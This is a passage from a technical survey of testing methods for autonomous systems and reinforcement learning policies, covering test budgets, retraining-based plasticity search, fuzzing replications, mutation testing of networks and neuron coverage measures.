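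This version requires many tests when regions are small. If five of the 256 configurations had been confirmed violations of a requirement, the estimated mass would have been about 0.02, which implies a budget of about 120 tests for that requirement alone. But at the confidence level that Chi and colleagues used, the lower bound on the mass would have been about 0.002, and the budget about 1,040 tests.

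Confirmation doesn't find omitted violations, because the tester only checks configurations inside the candidate region. An upper bound of 3.1% on the mass of omitted violations still allows a violating region with a mass of 0.2% or even 2%. A tester worried about such regions can ignore the polynomial and check every random configuration exactly. This takes more checks, but it finds every violation among the configurations drawn.

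### Choosing the distribution

All these masses and budgets depend on the distribution from which the tester draws configurations. Badings and colleagues show how much this matters with a drone that has to reach its target with probability at least 0.9. They first assumed that all weather conditions were equally likely, then that wind towards the north was twice as likely as wind in other directions. Each bound in the table holds with 99.99% confidence.

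| Assumed weather | Mass of the violating region | Tests for a 90% chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions equally likely | 5.4%–9.4% | 42 |
| More wind towards the north | 16.8%–23.0% | 13 |

The number of tests in each row uses the lower end of the range. The drone and the requirement are the same in both rows.

Even when a tester treats all values of a parameter as equally likely, the result depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a component's failure rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.1, and the system violates its requirement when the rate is above 0.05. If all rates are equally likely, the violating region has a probability mass of 0.50. If each factor of ten is equally likely, so that a rate between 0.0001 and 0.001 is as probable as one between 0.01 and 0.1, the mass is only 0.10. The number of tests needed for a 90% chance of finding a violation therefore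 rises from 4 to 22.

The distribution also has to describe how parameters vary together. Suppose a network fails only when packet loss and interference are both in the top fifth of their ranges. If each parameter is uniformly distributed, a random configuration falls in this region with probability 0.04 when the two are independent, but 0.20 when they always rise and fall together. Chi and colleagues drew every parameter independently in their experiments.

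A tester who has records of real conditions can draw from those. The method from Badings and colleagues needs only independent draws from the distribution, without a formula for it, and they suggest historical weather data as one source. Ninety consecutive days would not be independent draws, because the weather on one day resembles the weather on the next. Days picked at random from many years would be closer to what the method assumes.

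The testing distribution doesn't have to match the conditions in which the system will be used. In the earlier warehouse example, 1% of floors were oily, so a tester would need 230 random floors for a 90% chance of including at least one oily floor. If the tester makes 20% of the test floors oily, 11 are enough. But the tester still has to use the original 1% when estimating how many customers will have a problem.

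A test budget based on the wrong distribution can give false confidence. A tester who believes that the smallest region has a mass of 0.02 may stop after 114 tests. If the region's mass under real conditions is 0.002, there is an 80% chance that 114 configurations drawn from those conditions would all miss it.

### A separate policy for each requirement

Chi and colleagues analyse each requirement separately, with its own policy, so a tester can add a requirement without refitting the others. They call this a worst-case view, in which a system is vulnerable if some policy breaks at least one requirement.

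For some of their requirements, it is a best-case view. One requirement for the wireless network sets an upper limit on the lowest expected time any policy can achieve, so a configuration violates it only if every policy is too slow. At least eight of the 28 requirements have this form.

The difference can determine whether any configuration violates the requirement. In the first two-route example, suppose the short route's failure probability p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.5. With the worst policy at each p, the violating region has a mass of 0.5, and four tests are enough for a 90% chance of finding a violation. With the best policy at each p, no configuration violates the requirement. A robot that always takes the long route never violates it either, so a tester using the worst-case analysis would report a problem that this robot doesn't have.

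The opposite error is more dangerous, since the best-case analysis would find no violations even if the robot always took the short route. The drone results also assume the best policy for each configuration, because Badings and colleagues let the drone observe the weather and choose a new policy each day. A drone that followed the same policy every day could fail more often than they estimated.

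Using separate policies can also overstate how many requirements a system breaks at once. Suppose a robot must deliver quickly and avoid collisions. A policy that rushes might cause a collision, and one that waits too long might deliver late. The method could report both violations at the same configuration, even if no single policy causes both. As with exact verification, putting the deployed policy into the model first avoids these problems.

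## Testing learned policies in varied environments

A neural network policy is hard to put into a model for analysis, but a tester can still run it in a simulator and vary the environment parameters. Many such policies are trained with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error and a numerical reward. Training often takes place in a simulator with fixed values for quantities such as mass and friction.

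A tester who changes those values can check whether the policy still works as it is, or whether more training would make it work again. The second check matters only if the product will keep learning after release.

### Running a frozen policy

To test a policy as it is, the tester switches off learning and random exploration, then runs the policy many times at each new configuration. CartPole, a standard exercise for learned policies, simulates a cart that moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The policy earns one point per time step, up to 500, and the run ends early if the pole tilts more than 15 degrees or the cart strays too far. The task counts as solved at an average of 475 points. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, allow a 20% drop when conditions change, so a policy needs 380 points to pass.

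A tester can look for the edge of the region where the policy passes by doubling a parameter until the policy fails. In an example from Biagiola and Tonella, the pole's mass starts at 0.1 and the policy first fails at 0.4, so the edge lies between 0.2 and 0.4. They stop there because they use this step only to prepare their retraining tests. A tester who wants a more exact answer can keep testing the midpoint of the remaining interval. Five more tests narrow it to less than 0.01, so the whole search takes seven configurations, compared with about 390 for testing every 0.01 from 0.1 to 4.0.

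This search finds only one edge, but a policy can fail when a parameter moves in either direction. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CartPole policies with one set of physical values and then changed one value at a time. The table gives the range of average scores, out of 200, across four sets of results.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
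| Pole 10 times heavier | 200 |
| Pole 100 times lighter | 200 |
| Pole twice as long | 54–163 |
| Pole a tenth as long | 51–79 |
| Push a tenth as strong | 139–194 |

Changing the pole's mass did not affect the score, but making the pole longer or shorter lowered it. Each result comes from trying ten policies, so a single frozen policy could do worse. In CartPole, the policy receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, but not the pole's length, so it can't detect a change in length directly. A network with memory might infer the change from how the pole moves and adjust during a run, even with frozen weights.

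Random starting positions make scores vary between runs, so the boundary between passing and failing configurations is harder to locate. If scores at one configuration have a standard deviation of 150 points, the standard error of their average is about 34 points after 20 runs and 15 after 100. The average can also hide serious failures. A policy that balances the pole for all 500 steps in 76% of runs and drops it almost immediately in the rest averages about 380. If dropping the pole is dangerous, the tester should set a maximum failure rate.

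### Testing whether a policy can be retrained

Biagiola and Tonella call a policy's ability to adapt through further training its plasticity. Their tool, AlphaTest, maps the configurations to which a policy can adapt:

1. Train the policy at the original configuration, then use the doubling search to choose a step size for each parameter.
2. Build a coarse grid of configurations from these steps. Retrain copies of the policy at one configuration after another until they fail to adapt.
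3. Test midpoints between the failed configuration and the original one, changing one parameter at a time, until a success and a failure lie close together.
4. Repeat the search until every configuration on the coarse grid has a result.
5. Estimate the missing results on a finer grid from their neighbours, and calculate the share of that grid on which the policy adapts. This share is the adaptation volume.

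At each configuration, Biagiola and Tonella retrain three copies of the policy for up to half the original training time. The policy counts as adapting if at least two of them pass. Their example of the search varies the masses of both the cart and the pole.

| Cart mass | Pole mass | Copies that adapted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 4.0 | 0 of 3 | fails |
| 5.5 | 4.0 | 1 of 3 | fails |
| 5.5 | 2.05 | 2 of 3 | adapts |

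The last two rows are on either side of the edge. But three copies give only a rough answer near the edge. If each copy has a 70% chance of adapting, there is a 22% chance that fewer than two do. Using five copies instead of three roughly halved the standard error of the adaptation volume, but the search took 71% longer on average.

AlphaTest also saves time by assuming that configurations can only get harder as parameters move away from their original values. If the policy adapts to a cart mass of 4.0 and a pole mass of 1.6, the tool assumes it would also adapt to any lighter combination. This let Biagiola and Tonella skip between 43% and 95% of the configurations, and without it the searches would have taken about three and a half times as long. But the assumption can be wrong when parameters interact. The road-recognition network in the *Paracosm* study made more errors when only the lighting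 or only the number of lanes changed, but not when both did.

### Results of the retraining tests

Biagiola and Tonella tested policies from three learning algorithms. DQN learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, PPO adjusts the policy in small steps, and SAC combines both approaches while encouraging varied actions. They used CartPole and three other small control problems. The policy swings a rod upright in Pendulum, rocks an underpowered car out of a valley in MountainCar, and swings a two-part arm up to a set height in Acrobot. The table gives the adaptation volumes when two parameters varied.

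| Environment | Parameters varied | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | pole length, cart friction | 29% | 12% | 27% |
| Pendulum | time step, rod length | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| MountainCar | engine force, gravity | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Acrobot | length and centre of mass of the first link | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These percentages depend on the ranges tested. The CartPole tests covered pole lengths from 0.5 to 4.0, and no policy adapted to a length of 4.0. Extending the range to 8.0 would therefore more than halve the CartPole figures without any change in the policies. The figures can be used to compare policies within an environment, but they don't show that CartPole policies adapt better than MountainCar policies.

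The CartPole range also shows how much frozen and retrained policies can differ in the pole lengths they handle. Biagiola and Tonella set each algorithm's upper limit at four times the first value at which its frozen policy failed, then used the lowest limit for all three algorithms. That limit was 4.0, so at least one frozen policy must have first failed when the pole doubled in length to 1.0. After retraining, the DQN policy coped with lengths up to about 2.3 on a track without friction.

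PPO had the largest adaptation volume in three of the four environments. However, Biagiola and Tonella tested only one trained policy per algorithm in each environment, so another PPO policy might have done better or worse. The gap between PPO and DQN in CartPole is also small compared with the variation in PPO's results over five searches, which had a standard deviation equal to 30% of their average.

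A retrained policy can perform worse in the original environment. Biagiola and Tonella counted a loss of more than 5% of the original reward as forgetting. In MountainCar, PPO adapted to more configurations than the other two algorithms but forgot the original task in 45% of them, compared with 18% for SAC and 20% for DQN. Doubling the retraining budget raised the adaptation volumes of the weakest policy in each environment by 23% to 47%, but also led to more forgetting.

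AlphaTest found more pairs of neighbouring successes and failures than random search in 11 of the 12 combinations of algorithm and environment. Random search was a weak baseline because it chose a configuration at random and then tested only its near neighbours, so it found a pair only if the first configuration happened to be beside a boundary between success and failure.

All of these policies took less than four minutes to train. For PPO in CartPole, AlphaTest retrained three copies at about 18 configurations, which could take up to 27 times the original training time. If a large robot policy took a week to train, the same search could take 27 weeks on the same hardware.

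### Learning during gradual change

AlphaTest changes the environment in one jump, but wear on a machine builds up gradually. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after deployment, simulates such wear in a toy problem called Rusting Pendulum, where the damping changes over time. A policy fixed after training got worse as the damping moved away from its training values, while one that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. On an ordinary pendulum, the fixed policy eventually did as well as the one that kept learning.

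Some algorithms cope better with such changes than others. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changed CartPole's physics during learning, either abruptly or gradually. PPO adapted well, but DQN had more trouble. Biagiola and Tonella found a similar difference when they varied four CartPole parameters. The adaptation volume was 1.4% for PPO and 0.04% for DQN.

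A policy may also become worse at learning as training continues. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, when it played a repeating sequence of Atari games. AlphaTest retrains only newly trained policies, so its results may overestimate how well a policy can adapt after it has already adapted many times.

A policy's adaptation volume also depends on the retraining method, so developers who change the method have to measure the volume again. *An Intentional Forgetting-Driven Self-Healing Method For Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023) compared ordinary continued training with a repair method called Dr. DRL in CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot.

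### Searching for unfamiliar behaviour

A tester can also leave the environment parameters alone and vary where each run starts. MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced in 2022, does this by fuzzing, a method that creates new tests by making random changes to earlier ones. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe its main steps:

1. Run the policy from random initial states, and again from a slightly altered copy of each. The difference in total reward is the state's sensitivity.
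2. Choose one of these states, favouring the more sensitive ones, alter it slightly and run the policy from there.
3. If the policy fails, record the failure. Otherwise, keep the altered state for further changes if the run earned less reward than the one before the change, or if the run was novel.

To measure novelty, MDPFuzz fits a mixture of Gaussians, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the states seen in earlier runs. It fits a second mixture to pairs of consecutive states. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the score is:

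d = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Each fraction estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. A low score means the run looks unlike earlier ones, and Pang and colleagues treated runs scoring below 0.01 as novel.

This measures coverage of behaviour rather than parameters. If a CartPole run begins with the pole at an unusual angle, it may receive a low score even though the pole's mass and the track's friction haven't changed. Two runs with different friction values but almost the same movements receive almost the same score. A low score also doesn't show which parameter, if any, affected the policy's decisions. Dispersion and t-way coverage, by contrast, depend only on the test inputs.

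The score also tends to become extremely small or large on long runs. The values of p are probability densities, so both they and the fractions can be greater than 1. Over a run of 400 steps, the score is around 10⁻¹⁸ if every fraction is about 0.9, and around 10¹⁶ if every fraction is about 1.1. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most scores were either close to zero or extremely large, so changing the threshold made little difference. The scores also depend on units, since measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres divides each fraction by 100.

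### Replicating MDPFuzz

Pang and colleagues had reported that MDPFuzz found more failures than a plain version without the novelty score. Mazouni and Gotlieb found several faults in the original code:

- In a navigation test with several cooperating agents, the program stored references to the initial states instead of copies. The states changed during each run, so the program ended up altering final states, which tended to produce very short runs.
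- In the same test, the program created altered states to measure sensitivity but never ran the policy from them.
- In a test of a walking robot, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing.

The plain version was also missing for three of the four test cases. In the fourth, it wasted time calculating the novelty score without using it.

Mazouni and Gotlieb corrected the faults, added the missing versions and repeated the experiments. The plain version now found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four cases, all except driving in the CARLA simulator. Part of its advantage came from speed, since in those three cases it could run as many tests in under six hours as MDPFuzz ran in twelve.

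To compare the methods on an equal number of tests, they then reimplemented both versions from the published description and ran 5,000 tests with each. They also added random testing as a baseline and three new cases, making seven cases in total. MDPFuzz and the plain version both beat random testing in six cases. The plain version found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven, with 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision avoidance system. Calculating the novelty score more than doubled the running time in every case except CARLA.

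Lunar Lander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, was the one environment where fuzzing did not beat random testing. The policy fails from only about 0.5% of starting conditions, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested four million evenly spaced starting conditions and found that the failures were clustered. Neither version of the fuzzer benefited from this clustering, although a method that searches near promising tests should.

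Finding more failures also doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. In CARLA and the navigation test, random testing seemed to find more varied failures than the two fuzzers, which concentrated on particular groups. This comparison is only suggestive because it relied on two-dimensional pictures of data with up to 406 dimensions.

The replication shows only that this novelty score did not help MDPFuzz find more failures in these seven cases. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried other settings for the score and none changed the result, but they say more research is needed to extend the conclusion to other kinds of coverage guidance. They also didn't test whether the score could help judge an existing set of tests, which Gay and colleagues found to be a better use of code coverage.

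Another replication, *Reinforcement Learning For Online Testing Of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and Pietrantuono, 2024), found a similar problem with a different method. Generating driving tests with reinforcement learning did not beat random generation under the original study's settings.

### Testing the decisions that matter most

Testing a policy is more useful in states where a bad decision is more likely to cause harm. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) searches for a way to complete the task and records the states where the search has to backtrack. It then tests the policy near those states, because they tend to be dangerous.

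Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use an MDP of the environment to calculate how important each state is. For every state, they compute the probability of staying safe if the policy chooses the best actions in all untested states, and the probability if it chooses the worst. A state's importance is the most that the choice of action there can change the best-case probability.

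Suppose a robot must avoid an accident with probability at least 0.90. At a junction, it can turn left towards a ledge or right towards a hall. At the ledge, it avoids an accident with probability 0.98 if it moves slowly and 0.60 if it moves fast. In the hall, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.95.

| State | Best case | Worst case | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Ledge | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
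| Hall | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The tester checks the policy at the ledge first. If the policy moves slowly there, the worst case at the junction rises to 0.95, so a single check is enough to establish that the policy is safe in all three states. If the policy moves fast, the ledge is unsafe, and turning left at the junction is now much worse than turning right. This raises the junction's importance to 0.37, so the tester checks the junction next. The method thus traces an unsafe area back from the hazard to the decisions that lead there.

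Pranger and colleagues first tried this on a small grid where a robot could slip into lava. The first policy they tested had always started training from the same place. They needed to check its action in only 33 of the 196 states to classify 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they checked states in random order, they had to check almost all of them. They also verified that a second policy, trained from random starting places, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

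They also tested control policies that other researchers had computed for a drone flying among buildings, using a model with 25,517 states. The drone had to stay safe with probability at least 0.95. Of five policies designed for different amounts of wind noise, the three for the lowest levels were safe in every state where the drone could stay safe. The other two were unsafe in 15 and 775 such states. At one noise level, testing took 270 seconds when checking the most important states first, compared with 1,793 seconds when checking states in random order.

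For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. They marked the whole group as unsafe if any tested state failed, and as safe otherwise. With groups of about 25 states, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it no longer guaranteed that testing would find every unsafe state. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe and the tester starts runs from five of them, there is an 80% chance that the unsafe state isn't among the five.

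This method requires an MDP, which limits where testers can use it. They have to know the possible states and the probability of each outcome, and the model has to be small enough to analyse repeatedly. This is feasible for a grid or a simplified game, but much harder for a car that chooses its actions from camera images. Pranger and colleagues suggest learning the model during training, which would extend the method to more systems but make its guarantees depend on how accurate the learned model is.

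A tester who has a model could also use it to find out how much change a frozen policy can tolerate. If the policy doesn't observe the wind, its action in a given state stays the same when the wind changes. The tester could therefore keep the actions already checked, change the wind in the model and recalculate the probabilities, although other states might then need checking. The drone experiment did not do this; it tested each of the five policies only at the noise level that policy was designed for.

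## Treating a network's learned weights as parameters

Running a frozen network in varied conditions shows where it fails, but not which considerations its decisions depend on. For a planner with a cost function, parameter coverage investigates those considerations by changing one number in the decision rule and rerunning the scenario. A tester could also change a neural network's weights one at a time, since they are numbers in a file, but the result would be hard to interpret and the runs might never finish.

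### What a single weight stands for

A learned weight has no stated meaning, so showing that it affected a drive doesn't show which consideration mattered. Its position in the network also means little. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) point out in *TensorMutation* that reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. If the developers retrain the network, the weight in position 48,213 may do a completely different job, so an old coverage result doesn't apply to it, whereas a speeding penalty keeps its meaning from one release to the next.

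Networks with weights of different sizes can make the same decisions. Many networks use units that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit, along with any constant it adds, and halving all the weights out of it leaves every decision unchanged.

### A network with two units

A tiny network shows why almost any test can cover a learned weight under one comparison and almost none under another. Suppose its only input, x, ranges from 0 (clear road) to 1 (obstacle just ahead). Two units each multiply x by 1, and the network multiplies both results by 0.6 and adds them, so its output is 1.2x. One car uses this output as its braking force. Another brakes fully if the output exceeds 0.5 and otherwise doesn't brake.

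The table shows the results of multiplying one of the four weights by each of the seven factors from the 2019 planner experiment. The results are the same whichever weight the tester picks.

| Multiplier | Output at x = 1 | Second car | Output at x = 0.6 | Second car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 1.20 | brakes | 0.72 | brakes |
| 0 | 0.60 | brakes | 0.36 | doesn't brake |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | brakes | 0.54 | brakes |
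| 0.9 | 1.14 | brakes | 0.68 | brakes |
| 1.1 | 1.26 | brakes | 0.76 | brakes |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | brakes | 0.90 | brakes |
| 2 | 1.80 | brakes | 1.08 | brakes |
| 10 | 6.60 | brakes | 3.96 | brakes |

For the first car, all 28 mutants change the braking force, so any test with an obstacle covers every weight. A controller gain causes the same problem, and counting only differences above a threshold would help in the same limited way.

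For the second car, no mutant changes the decision at x = 1, so that test covers nothing. Yet the decision depends entirely on these weights, and the car would never brake if both units stopped working. Either unit alone is enough to produce this decision, much as either of two penalties was enough to keep a car behind a slow truck.

The test at x = 0.6 covers all four weights, but it involves no new consideration. It only moves the obstacle further away, which puts the output closer to the braking threshold.

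The choice of multipliers is also harder to justify than for cost weights, because learned weights are often negative, whereas a negative penalty makes no sense. If the tester adds a multiplier of −1, applying it to either of the two outgoing weights reduces the output at x = 1 to zero, so the test now covers half of the weights.

Larger networks show both extremes. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used each of several methods to make 20 mutants of a network that recognises handwritten digits. For each method, they counted the images that some of the 20 mutants classified correctly and others didn't. The share was 0.28% when they multiplied weights by random noise and 99.97% when they inverted the outputs of randomly chosen units.

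### A million weights

A network with one million weights is small by current standards. Trying seven values of each of its weights in ten scenarios, with 30 repeats to allow for noise, would take 2.1 billion runs. At one minute per run, that is about 4,000 years on one machine. The same test of the planner's six cost weights would take about nine days.

Random variation would also make many irrelevant weights appear covered. With seven mutants per weight, each has about a 23% chance of appearing covered in a single scenario, so about 230,000 of the million weights would appear covered even if none had any effect.

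A tester could instead sample 1,000 weights at random and estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share of all weights that the tests cover. This would still take four years. It wouldn't show which of the other weights the tests missed, but the weights have no names, so the tester would lose little.

Backpropagation, the method that training uses to adjust weights, is much faster for small changes. In one pass, it calculates how a tiny change to any weight would affect the output for a given input. In the two-unit network at x = 1, it would show that raising any weight by 1% raises the output by 0.006. But it doesn't show whether a large change would alter the decision, or how one altered decision would affect the rest of a drive.

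### Retraining with different reward weights

A policy trained by reinforcement learning does have some named parameters. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-legged robot whose reward encourages movement and penalises vibration and energy use. Developers must set a weight for each part of the reward, and these weights can greatly affect what the robot learns.

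The tester has to train a new policy for every value of a reward weight. Testing six reward weights at seven values each, with ten random seeds per value, takes 420 training runs, plus ten for the original values. The seeds determine the network's starting weights and the random events during training. The 420 runs take 28 hours if each takes four minutes, or eight years on the same hardware if each takes a week.

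Ten seeds may not be enough. Suppose the success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and halving the energy penalty lowers the average by 10 points. Comparing ten policies trained with each penalty would detect this difference only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 36 seeds for each version, or 1,512 training runs for the 42 altered versions.

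Thomas and colleagues train the original and altered versions from the same seeds. This can remove some of the variation, but probably less than it would in a simulator with a fixed policy, because once the reward changes, the policy starts to choose different actions and gain different experience, even if it began with the same weights.

A positive result also means something different than it does for a cost weight. Two policies trained with identical rewards but different seeds may drive differently in the same scenario, so the tester has to compare groups of policies. From a positive result, the tester learns that the energy penalty affects what training tends to produce, but the deployed network might behave the same way in that scenario with or without the penalty.

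### Mutating trained networks

Researchers have been mutating neural networks since 2018, mostly to judge test sets for classifiers. According to *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), DeepMutation changed both the training process and networks that had already been trained. DeepMutation++ let testers mutate more kinds of networks, and DeepCrime based its changes to training on faults that developers had made.

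DeepMutation++ creates mutants of a trained network by adding noise to its weights, shuffling them, blocking neurons or duplicating layers. A test set kills a mutant for a given class, such as images of the digit 7, if the mutant misclassifies a test image of that class that the original classified correctly. DeepCrime changes the training program, for example by deleting training data or lowering the learning rate. It trains the altered program 20 times and uses a statistical test to compare the mutants' accuracy with that of repeatedly trained originals.

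Both tools need the correct answer for each test image, whereas Laurent and colleagues tested their planner by comparing drives, which doesn't require one. A tester could also apply DeepMutation++'s changes to a driving network and compare the drives, but would have the same problems as with the two-unit network.

Avoiding retraining saves a lot of time. Ahmed and colleagues cite a comparison on one small digit classifier in which DeepMutation++, which does not retrain, took less than 49 minutes and DeepCrime, which does, took more than 123 hours. But drastic changes to a finished network often produce mutants that any test set can kill. Kim and colleagues compared each full test set with a weak version containing only inputs that were easy for the network. When neurons were blocked in the digit network, the weak set's mutation score was only about 1% lower than the full set's, so these mutants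 barely distinguished a good test set from a poor one.

*MuFF* therefore uses gentler changes. One of its methods picks 5% of the weights at random and shrinks them all by the same factor, without changing their signs. It uses a binary search to look for the smallest reduction that is still detectable with the training data. Kim and colleagues report that the resulting mutants were much better than those of DeepMutation++ at separating strong tests from weak ones, and that *MuFF* made mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime. Changing weights in groups reduces the number of mutants, but a random 5% of the weights has no more meaning than a single weight.

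These comparisons don't show whether mutants resemble real faults. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 12 networks that each had a faulty and a corrected version. For each mutant, they compared the test inputs that detected it with those that detected the real fault. If ten inputs detect the fault, eight detect the mutant, and three detect both, the overlap is 3 out of 15 distinct inputs, or 0.20.

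Their own tool uses a second neural network to predict how a training fault would change the weights. This second network was trained on 25,252 pairs of original and mutated networks, and the tool can then produce a mutant without retraining.

| Method | What it changes | Median overlap with real faults |
|---|---|---|
| *TensorMutation* | weights, by the predicted effect of a training fault | 0.181 |
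| DeepCrime | training data or settings, then retrains | 0.130 |
| Random control | weights, by random amounts of the same total size as *TensorMutation*'s | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | weights, neurons or layers, by fixed rules | 0.058 |

All the overlaps are low. Only the difference between *TensorMutation* and DeepMutation++ is statistically significant, so most of *TensorMutation*'s advantage may come from the size of its changes rather than from which weights it changes. Two of the 12 networks had test sets too poor to show any overlap for any method. One of these sets had 200 inputs, but only two were distinct.

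Another of their results bears on whether a change to the weights can represent anything specific. On nine networks outside the tool's training data, they compared its predicted weight changes with those that retraining produced. The networks with more accurate predictions did not have mutants that behaved more like the retrained networks (correlation −0.08).

All of these networks were small classifiers, so the figures may not hold for policies. A policy's errors can build up during a run because each action affects the next input.

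### Mutating the training of a policy

Two tools mutate reinforcement learning programs in a similar way to DeepCrime. RLMutation, which Tambon and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the policy's observations, the learning algorithm or the network's structure. Thomas and colleagues based muPRL on faults they found in 2,787 posts on GitHub and Stack Exchange. They derived 15 kinds of change and implemented eight, including shortening training and changing the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. They left out changes to the reward itself because these would need separate code for each task.

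A test in *muPRL* is a starting situation, such as the position and speed of the cart in CartPole. The procedure is:

1. Train ten original policies and ten mutants from the same ten seeds.
2. Run each pair on the tests and use Fisher's exact test to check whether the mutant fails significantly more often.
3. Leave out pairs in which the original fails more often than the mutant.
4. Count the mutant as killed if it fails significantly more often in at least half of the remaining pairs.

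Unlike parameter coverage, *muPRL* ignores changes that improve the policy, because its mutants stand for faults.

Thomas and colleagues compared a weak set of tests with a strong one. The weak set contained the 50 easiest of 200 random starting situations. For the strong set, they trained a neural network to predict failures and used it to choose 100 difficult situations. A sensitivity of 0 means that the strong tests killed no more mutants than the weak ones, and a sensitivity of 1 means that the weak tests killed none of the mutants that the strong tests killed. The table gives averages over the kinds of change. TQC is the same hybrid kind of learning algorithm as SAC.

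| Task and algorithm | Pairs killed, weak tests | Pairs killed, strong tests | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 66% | 71% | 0.11 |
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% | 0.18 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 31% | 77% | 0.60 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8% | 73% | 0.90 |
| Parking a car, SAC | 20% | 95% | 0.80 |
| Parking a car, TQC | 3% | 53% | 0.96 |
| Humanoid robot, SAC | 0% | 17% | 1.00 |
| Humanoid robot, TQC | 5% | 10% | 0.50 |

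On CartPole and Lunar Lander, the two tasks where Thomas and colleagues could compare the tools, RLMutation's sensitivity never exceeded 0.04. Its mutants were too easy to detect. Even the weak tests killed at least 83% of the mutants that any test could kill.

Sensitivity can be high even when the strong tests kill few pairs. On the humanoid robot with SAC, they killed only 17% of the pairs, but the weak tests killed none, so the sensitivity was 1. The comparison also favoured the strong tests. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate failure predictor for each mutant, so the tests were tailored to the mutants they had to kill. The strong set was also twice as large as the weak one. If the original never fails, six failures by the mutant are enough for a significant result with either set, but six is 12% of the weak tests and only 6% of the strong ones.

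Some changes also had such a large effect that killing the mutant was uninformative. For the humanoid robot trained with SAC, three-quarters of the new discount factors produced detectable mutants, but each of these mutants failed in more than 90% of the training situations that the original had handled.

The link to fault finding is therefore indirect. The mutations imitate faults that developers reported, but the experiment measured how well tests detect the mutations, not whether tests that kill more mutants also reveal more real faults in a policy.

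### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure that leaves the network unchanged. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the threshold's effect with a six-neuron network, whose coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

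Neuron coverage can't show that a neuron affected the decision, because the tester changes nothing in the network. In the two-unit network, the input x = 1 activates both units. With a threshold of 0, this one test gives full neuron coverage, although it covers none of the second car's weights.

Sign-sign coverage, one of many later refinements, adapts MC/DC to networks. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes it as measuring whether a change in the sign of one neuron's output independently affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer. This is closer to parameter coverage because it requires the change to have an effect. But the effect only has to reach the next layer, and later layers can still mask it.

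Early studies reported that tests with high neuron coverage found more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this was probably due to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail. Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the link between coverage and faults more directly by adding a term to two standard methods for making adversarial examples, so that the images would also activate more neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car.

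Harel-Canada and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network in only 2 of their 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. They warn against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, though they don't conclude that it is useless. Gay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about code coverage.

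A more recent measure called NLC uses the neurons' actual outputs instead of a threshold. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of the outputs across the tests. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can reduce NLC. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

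NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Parameter coverage of cost weights has neither problem in a simulator without noise, because adding a scenario can't make a covered weight uncovered and the maximum is 100%.

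Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by how many adversarial examples a test set contains. A set of only unusual cases might reveal many faults while leaving ordinary driving untested, so it could deserve a low coverage score. This objection weakens the case against neuron coverage as well as the case for it, since Harel-Canada and colleagues also used adversarial examples.

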